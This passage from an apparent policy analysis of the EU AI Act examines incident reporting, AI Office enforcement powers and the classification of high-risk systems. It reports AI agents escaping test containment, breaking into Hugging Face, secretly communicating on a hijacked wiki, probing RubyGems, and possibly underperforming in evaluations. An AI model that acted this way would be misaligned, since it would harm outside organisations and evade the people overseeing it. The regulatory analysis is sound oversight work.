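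Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind it.

### Applying the definition and the deadlines

The agents count as AI systems for the purposes of the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act. The causal link is also clear, because the agents carried out the attack themselves.

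The harm is harder to classify under the Act. Nobody was reported hurt. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and the disruption doesn't seem to have been irreversible. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records that no customer data was stolen, which weakens an argument based on data protection. The remaining category is serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the Act doesn't specify how much damage counts as serious.

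The question is much easier to answer under the Code, because its five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. As a signatory, OpenAI would have little basis for treating the attack as too minor to report. A company that hadn't signed could argue that the Code can't add a fifth harm to the Act's definition, and that a break-in without serious damage isn't reportable. The Commission could reply that the damage was serious enough to count as harm to property, and no court has settled the point.

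OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by 21 July, so under the Code its first report was due by 26 July at the latest. If it worked out the connection on 17 July, the report was due by 22 July. A first report could have given the dates, the victim, the models involved and a rough chain of events. A full explanation would have taken longer, since OpenAI was still giving the METR team more complete records in mid-August. If OpenAI filed its first report on 26 July and the case was still open four weeks later, an interim report was due by 23 August. If it then considered the incident resolved on 26 August, the final report was due by 25 October.

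The reporting duty already applied in July, although the Commission's power to fine providers began only on 2 August.

### When EU officials found out

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, as reported in the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

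*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports a different account from a Commission official, who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. In the Anthropic incident, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

If the official was right, the AI Office knew before the blog post. But Benifei's complaint may still be accurate for members of the Parliament and the public, because Article 55 requires reports to authorities but doesn't require anyone to publish them. A provider can also inform an official by phone or email without filing a report that meets the Code's requirements.

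### Do the duties cover models that are still being tested?

OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to the internal model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This raises the question of whether a provider must report what an unreleased model does.

Three provisions suggest that the reporting duty doesn't apply before a model is placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a GPAI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A "provider" is defined as someone who places a model on the market. Küsters concludes from Article 2(8) and the link between Article 55 and market access that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty.

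The opposite view also has support in the text. Recital 115 calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from development, and the Code's commitment on reporting covers the model's entire lifecycle. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this offers only limited support, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape from a closed test isn't a planned trial.

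The European Commission's guidelines offer a partial answer. Because they treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, an unreleased version can share the legal status of a released one. They also expect providers to manage systemic risks from the start of that run. The Commission's view that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market matters here too. Applied to incidents, these positions produce different results for different models:

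| Model involved | Does the reporting duty probably apply? |
|---|---|
| A released model that the provider is testing again | Yes, because it is already on the market |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a released model | Yes, if the Commission's view of the lifecycle is right |
| A model from a new run that staff use to operate a customer service | Yes, if the Commission's view of internal use is right |
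| A model from a new run that the provider has only tested | Doubtful, because of Article 2(8) |

The simplest basis for a reporting duty in the July case is that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had reporting duties because this model was available in Europe. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, so it was on sale by the time OpenAI named its models as the source of the attack. If only the internal model had attacked, the duty would depend on whether that model came from the same pre-training run as a released one. Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) similarly argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

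The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. This would close much of the gap, but it stretches the definition, which requires a company to supply a model for distribution or use on the EU market. Providers would also be unsure of their duties until the Commission had assessed their case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's approach didn't provide enough legal certainty.

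Under a strict reading of the exemption, a provider wouldn't have to report that its model had broken into another company, even though it has to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold and, under the Code, assess its risks while training is still under way. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

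### Proposals for closing the gap

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report serious incidents that happen in tests before release. It could do this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting channel. He compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Lagodinsky also wants the Commission to quickly explain how it reads the exemption, and thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption is that broad.

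Guidance would be faster than an amendment, and it could make the exemption depend on where the harm occurs. Failures inside a closed test would remain exempt, but providers would have to report a model that damages or enters someone else's systems. A provider could still challenge the guidance in court, because guidance can't override Article 2(8). An amendment stating that the reporting duty applies to incidents during development would remove the doubt. Until either is adopted, providers should report attacks on outside systems even if they think the exemption applies, since a report takes little work compared with the investigation they need to carry out anyway.

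### Near misses and the amount of reporting

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web found that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. But the agents had found a way to communicate outside OpenAI's control, and similar behaviour preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

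The Code doesn't require a separate report for each near miss, but the final report on a serious incident should include data on related near misses. A near miss can also require a provider to update its Model Report. If no serious incident follows, the AI Office may learn of the near miss only through that update. Laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI points out that they use the same four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm.

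Companies have reasons to underreport incidents. A report can attract investigators and bad publicity, and a vague threshold makes it easier to defend not reporting. This pressure can affect outside researchers too. METR acknowledged that weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting independent researchers affected some judgement calls in its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

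If providers had to report everything, the few reports that mattered would be easy to overlook. Twenty providers each reporting five minor escapes a week would send the AI Office about 5,200 reports a year. A better rule might require a prompt report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, and a regular summary of failures that stay inside the company. METR has proposed something close to this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under its proposal, companies would log incidents systematically, and the most serious would get a deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

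Changing the threshold won't help if the provider never collects the evidence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents against ten real and constructed cases. They found that such criteria depend on clear definitions and available data, and that gaps in either make them systematically miss incidents. The wiki case had both problems, since the harm didn't fit the definition and OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch the agents.

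The reporting rules probably also miss incidents involving many agents. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the EU's draft guidance and template on serious incidents for assuming a single failure by one agent, with a simple chain of cause and effect. In an incident involving 700 agents, for example, each agent's actions may look minor on their own. The Code lets a provider cover several similar incidents in one report, but someone first has to notice that they are connected.

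### Reports known to have been filed

There is no public register of incident reports under Article 55, so most of what is known comes from journalists' questions to the Commission.

| Incident | What is publicly known about a report |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. The date isn't public. |
| Takeover of the German wiki, spring 2026 | The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report, but one later article states that OpenAI didn't file one. |
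| Activity on RubyGems, a software registry, May 2026 | OpenAI had filed no formal report by 18 September. |
| Anthropic's access to three organisations | Anthropic informed the Commission. No formal report is publicly confirmed. |

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters and a named Commission spokesperson, says the Commission received a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* mentions only in passing that there was none. The spokesperson's confirmation is the stronger evidence. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also records it and dates it to 7 September. The spokesperson wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

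The RubyGems case shows how much incident reporting depends on the provider's judgement. Independent researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

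The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after it found that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

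## How the AI Office inspects and enforces

The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents are an early step in a procedure that can end with a fine. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out the main powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds rules on access to models, outside experts and the rights of the company under investigation. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

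| Stage | Legal basis | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | No formal power | Nothing, though a refusal to talk invites a formal request |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Supply documents and answers by the deadline |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Give the Commission or its experts access to the model |
| Measures | Article 93 | Comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
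| Fine | Article 101 | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can skip the dialogue. It can also use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine.

In the worked example of cyber tiers, the company released its model in September 2027 as Tier 1 after testing it on only 20 well-defended systems, too few to rule out Tier 2. Suppose the AI Office reads the Model Report and doubts the result.

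### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office would probably talk to the company first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says that formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The office has held such dialogues since August 2025 to check how providers assess and reduce systemic risks and to help them improve. Mätzler found the office's supervision in that first year very cooperative.

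The Commission responded to the summer's incidents in the same way. It was discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

In the example, the AI Office asks for the transcripts of all 20 attacks, and the company sends a two-page summary. The Commission hasn't yet made a formal request, so it can't fine the company for sending only a summary.

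### Requests for information

The AI Office can use requests under Article 91 to obtain technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to prepare by deciding who is responsible for a reply, who checks its accuracy, and when to involve senior staff and lawyers. It also recommends making sure a company's compliance documents agree with one another. If the Model Report in the example records ten attempts by the model at each system but the engineers' logs show four, the company should find the error before the AI Office does.

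The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but weren't as simple as that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A Commission spokesman said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

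On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, had written that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply.

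Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, including their summaries of training content. A smaller group of leading developers had to explain:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
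- what access they give external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of their models after release.

This fits Mätzler's account of extra questions for some providers. However, Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't sent requests to every provider, because it had recently been in close dialogue with some of them. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the scientific panel in October that the security questions also covered whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

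### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also learn about problems from outsiders and from a provider's own staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced three channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
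| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or GPAI models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build systems on a GPAI model | Alleged infringements by the model's provider |

The Complaint Tool covers systems, not models as such. The public can still use it to complain about a chatbot sold by the provider of its underlying model, because the AI Office supervises systems that run on their provider's own model.

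A downstream company may hesitate to complain about a provider whose model it needs. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warned that the provider could retaliate with higher prices, worse access or an end to the service. Uuk wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text doesn't explicitly include this rule, although the Commission promises to keep information from all three channels confidential. The regulation does give downstream complainants the right to comment before the Commission closes a case that their complaint started.

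### Evaluating the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered isn't enough, or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the company's internal tests and safeguards. If the Office then wants access to the model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the type of access, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum connection speeds so that the provider can't slow the tests down.

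The Act itself mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation is much more specific. The Commission may demand:

- internal access, up to every level that the provider's own employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

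The access has to be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check a copyright policy. For a systemic risk, the list allows white-box testing. Uuk points out that deeper access would help detect deliberate underperformance, which METR couldn't rule out when it tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025.

Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions without safety mitigations, but the final text doesn't guarantee this. However, if a provider's employees can use a version that doesn't refuse requests, the Commission can ask for the same access.

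The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests, so that the provider doesn't learn the questions. But logs also help the provider notice intruders, and an evaluator's account with access to the weights would be a valuable target for a thief. The regulation allows the Commission to restrict logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which leaves room for ordinary security logs.

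In the example, the Commission gets access to the version without refusals and repeats the test on 200 well-defended systems. The model exploits flaws in 64 of them, or 32%. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 39%, entirely above the 25% threshold for Tier 2, so the company has been selling a Tier 2 model with Tier 1 safeguards.

### The Commission's own experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Because they work for the Commission, they don't have the same conflict of interest as evaluators a provider hires.

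To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier appointments to run evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission must consider these factors, but none automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk thinks the test is weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars people who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years from its scientific committees, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts about their interests over the past five. The AI test also omits research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards, although evaluators may depend on these more than on a formal contract.

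A stricter test would exclude some of the few people who know how to evaluate a frontier model. Uuk therefore proposed admitting experts straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards. In both periods, experts would be banned from joining a provider within 12 months of an appointment. The final regulation has neither rule, but it does require a declaration of interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft.

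A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging the expert.

### Measures, commitments and interim orders

Once the AI Office has found a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can request measures under Article 93. It can require the company to meet its duties or reduce the risk. The most severe measures are restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Recall works reasonably well for a model that runs on the provider's servers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

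Before requesting measures, the office may hold another structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

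The company in the example might offer to restrict the model's advanced security functions to vetted teams, as its own Framework requires for Tier 2. That would put the safeguard in place within weeks, while a contested case could take years. If the company later broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen the proceedings.

The Commission can also order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can do this only before it opens proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, because a long investigation may reveal an urgent danger halfway through. The final regulation kept the limit, so once proceedings are open, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

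A provider could well challenge the first interim order in court. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. The provider could argue that a power to keep a model off the market goes beyond such arrangements.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

If the company refuses to change anything, the Commission can open proceedings. It sends preliminary findings, and the company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late, but the company can request an extension before the deadline.

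The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential information removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions, but they can't share them with the company. This matters if the file contains, for example, a competitor's test results. Neither the company nor these outside experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

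For a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the grounds, which include:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
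- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The same maximum fine applies to each, so a company gains no legal advantage by hiding a breach instead of admitting it. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €60 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

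Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. As a share of turnover, the maximum is still lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act or the 4% in the EU's data protection law.

In the example, the company might reply that it used 20 systems in good faith. The Commission could call that negligent, because the company could have worked out how uncertain its result was before releasing the model.

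A single fine may not persuade a company to end a breach that earns it more than the fine. EU laws on digital platforms therefore provide for periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. The implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but neither it nor the Act sets an amount or a procedure for them, an objection Uuk raised about the draft.

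### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it ends. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting any time the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

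If the company in the example corrects its safeguards on 1 March 2028, the Commission has until 1 March 2033 to impose a fine. A request for information on 1 February 2032 would extend that deadline to 1 February 2037. The deadline could not be extended beyond 1 March 2038. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The real cases, involving OpenAI and Anthropic, had not gone beyond requests for information by 6 December 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, which implies that it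 hadn't yet demanded access to either company's models. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU.

The Act's exemption for research and testing is the main legal obstacle. The same sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory doesn't depend on whether the companies had to report the incidents, and it has some support in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development. Legal experts nonetheless doubt that the Act requires companies to assess risks during internal research.

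Both companies could also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because they disclosed these incidents in July, before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the weaknesses behind the incidents, such as poor isolation of test environments, continued after that date.

### Whether the office has enough people

Published figures for the AI Office's staff are hard to reconcile:

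| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | The evaluation unit in July 2026 | Stan |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit | Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament |
| 38 | "Additional" people who would begin monitoring AI companies | Associated Press |
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office | Virkkunen's reply |
| At least 160 | Recommended staff for GPAI supervision by 2030 | Pour Demain, a think tank |

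*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports Virkkunen's figures, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports the 38. Stan's 36 people and the 40 in the safety unit may be mostly the same people. The 38 could be new staff or, again, mostly the same people.

Christoph, who cites Pour Demain's recommendation, also considers the office badly understaffed for its task. If only the 36 count, the office has less than a quarter of the 160. That comparison may be unfair, because supervising GPAI models also includes work on copyright and documentation that an evaluation unit might not do. If the 38 are all new and join the 40 in the safety unit, the total is 78, about half of the 160. The whole office has close to 160 staff, but it has many other tasks, including enforcing rules for AI systems that run on their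 provider's own model and for those built into very large online platforms.

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, and 15 of the 36 staff can work on evaluations full-time. They could complete about 12 evaluations a year, so evaluating 30 models once would take about two and a half years. Outside experts would speed this up, but staff would still have to choose and supervise them and act on the results.

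Funding also limits the AI Office. The UK's AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

### Cooperation or early formal action

A small office has good reasons to prefer dialogue to formal cases. Dialogue takes less work, and engineers may speak more openly when lawyers don't have to approve each sentence. Losing an early case about the research exemption could also restrict the Commission for years.

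But dialogue depends on what companies choose to share, and the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. 高 reports that Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who complained about learning of the July attack from a blog post, called on the office to use its powers more actively.

Christoph argues that early formal steps can change behaviour even without fines. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes platforms still began to take their duties more seriously, but offers no measurements of this effect. The team behind those cases also had more staff than the AI Office, and years of experience with competition law.

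The Commission can get many of the benefits of both approaches from requests for information, which are formal but easy to send. Christoph recommended in May that the AI Office begin by sending them to every signatory of the Code, and the office did something fairly close to that in August. The weak point is that it spared some developers because it was already talking to them. A misleading answer in an informal dialogue probably doesn't carry the same risk of a fine as one in reply to a formal request. Sending those developers the same questions would take the office little work and would put every company's answers on record.

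Evaluations are too expensive to use as widely, so the office would do better to save them for models like the one in the example, where a provider's own evidence leaves real doubt about the tier. Each evaluation would also influence more companies if they could see the result. Uuk asked for published summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation doesn't require them, so a provider may never learn that the Commission rejected a competitor's 20-system test as too small.

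## How model triggers compare with classification by use

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 cover only GPAI models. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model normally answers to a national authority, under rules that depend on what the tool is for. The two designs differ on most practical questions:

| Question | GPAI model with systemic risk | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| When do the duties start? | Once the provider knows that training will pass 10^25 FLOP, often before training begins | Before the system reaches the market or goes into service |
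| Who bears them? | The model's provider | The system's provider, with lighter duties for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) |
| What evidence do they demand? | Tests of dangerous abilities, risk estimates and proof of security | Documentation, data checks and accuracy figures for the stated purpose |
| Which harms do they catch? | Large-scale harm from advanced abilities, such as cyberattacks | Harm in listed settings, such as an unfair rejection for a job |
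| Which harms do they miss? | Harm from weaker models, or from the way a product uses a model | Harm from uses that nobody listed or intended |
| How certain is a company's status? | Very certain far above the threshold, less so below it | Very certain for a specialised tool, less so for a general assistant |
| How many companies do they affect? | The few that can afford the largest training runs | Everyone who makes or uses a listed kind of system |
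| How could a company avoid them? | By distilling a larger model or splitting training with another company | By misdescribing the purpose or claiming an exemption |

Many companies in the high-risk group are small. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 therefore lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and simplify parts of their quality management.

### Certainty and evasion

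A company that sells a CV sorter can be almost sure that its product is high-risk. A general chatbot is harder to classify because it can rank job applicants even if its provider didn't intend that use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment.

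The guidelines don't bind anyone, so a provider could still argue that only its stated purpose counts. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the underlying legal question as unsettled. The Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

Under the draft, having a person make the final decision doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Splitting a product into parts doesn't change the classification either. If one module scores CVs, another sorts the scores and a third emails the top ten applicants, the European Commission would assess all three as one system. The compute threshold is easier to avoid by splitting the work, because two unrelated companies can train a model in turns without either becoming responsible.

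For software in physical products, the provider's intentions matter less. The European Commission gives the example of software that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form.

### A frontier model in a hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A software company licenses it and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to fill vacancies.

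| Company | What it must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents and tell the software company what the model can and can't do | Now |
| Software company | Manage risks to applicants, check its data for bias, document the tool and its accuracy, make human oversight possible, assess conformity and register the tool | 2 December 2027 |
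| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

The software company can't easily escape these duties, because its tool evaluates people's suitability for work. This is profiling, so the exemption for low-risk systems isn't available. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says a tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, as long as the tool's output heavily influences who advances. The rules also cover the selection of freelancers and platform workers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

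If the tool shortlists 20% of men and 14% of equally qualified women, and 500,000 women apply through it in a year, 30,000 fewer women are shortlisted than would be at the men's rate. The gap may come from the model, the software company's instructions to it or the supermarket's selection criteria. Only testing the finished tool on realistic applications is likely to reveal the gap.

If the Act contained only the model rules, nobody would have to run that test. The developer might consider discrimination in its risk assessment, but it could drop the risk as not specific to advanced models. The provider of a rival tool built on a small model would have no duties under the Act.

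If only the use-based rules existed, the software company would test the ranking, but the Act wouldn't require anyone to check whether the same model could help criminals find security flaws, or require the developer to protect the weights from theft. The software company would have no reason to do either, because neither task relates to hiring.

### A small medical-image classifier

A company that sells software to flag possible tumours in chest X-rays might use a common kind of image network with about 25 million parameters. Training the network on one image once takes roughly 2.5 × 10^10 operations, so 50 passes over 200,000 images take about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP, or one 40-millionth of the compute threshold. The network performs only one task, so it isn't a GPAI model and Chapter V doesn't apply.

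The use-based rules probably classify diagnostic software as high-risk, because EU medical device law generally requires an independent conformity assessment for it. According to the European Commission's draft, the AI Act relies on that law's own risk classes, so software that the manufacturer is allowed to certify itself wouldn't be high-risk by this route.

From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer must meet the high-risk requirements as well as medical device law. The amended Act in the Official Journal of the European Union makes the AI requirements part of the existing assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate one. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited. Hospitals that use the classifier must follow its instructions and have competent staff oversee it.

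These duties address the danger of missed tumours. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of tumours on the scanners that produced its training images but only 85% on older ones. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, a hospital with older scanners would miss 150 instead of 50. A compute threshold could not reveal this problem. Patients would lose nothing if the model rules were removed, because the classifier poses no danger beyond its intended use, but without the use-based rules they would depend entirely on medical device law.

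### The case for each design

Both cases support use-based rules, because the harm to applicants and patients depends on how well a product works in its setting. Regulators can ask for evidence about that setting, such as error rates on older scanners. A company that uses the same model to write product descriptions doesn't have to produce that evidence. Use-based rules also protect people from weak models, which can do serious damage when an employer or a public authority relies on them.

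Model triggers have an advantage when the danger doesn't depend on a legitimate use. A criminal could use a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, even though that isn't its intended purpose. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the high-risk rules require providers to consider it, but only for systems that are already high-risk for another reason. Other dangers arise before a product exists. Someone could steal a model's weights, or the model could attack outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

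Fixing a problem in the model can also be cheaper. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. The model's provider can reduce this more reliably than hundreds of downstream companies that each add their own filter.

The two arguments mostly concern different harms, so neither is a good reason to abolish the other design. It is harder to say whether each set of rules covers the harms it is meant to.

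### Fixed lists and self-assessment

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A use not on the list isn't high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous it may be. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that the legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that the Act's categories are predefined and rigid, and that providers largely certify their own compliance.

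The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses by delegated act. But under Article 7, a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. Only legislators can add a ninth area, and waiting for them to act can delay protection. Legislators also have to amend the separate list of prohibited practices, and they added the new ban on sexual images made without consent only after people were already widely using tools for making them.

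Providers also assess for themselves whether an Annex III system is exempt. A system that doesn't profile people can be exempted if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's view that industry lobbying produced these broad exemptions.

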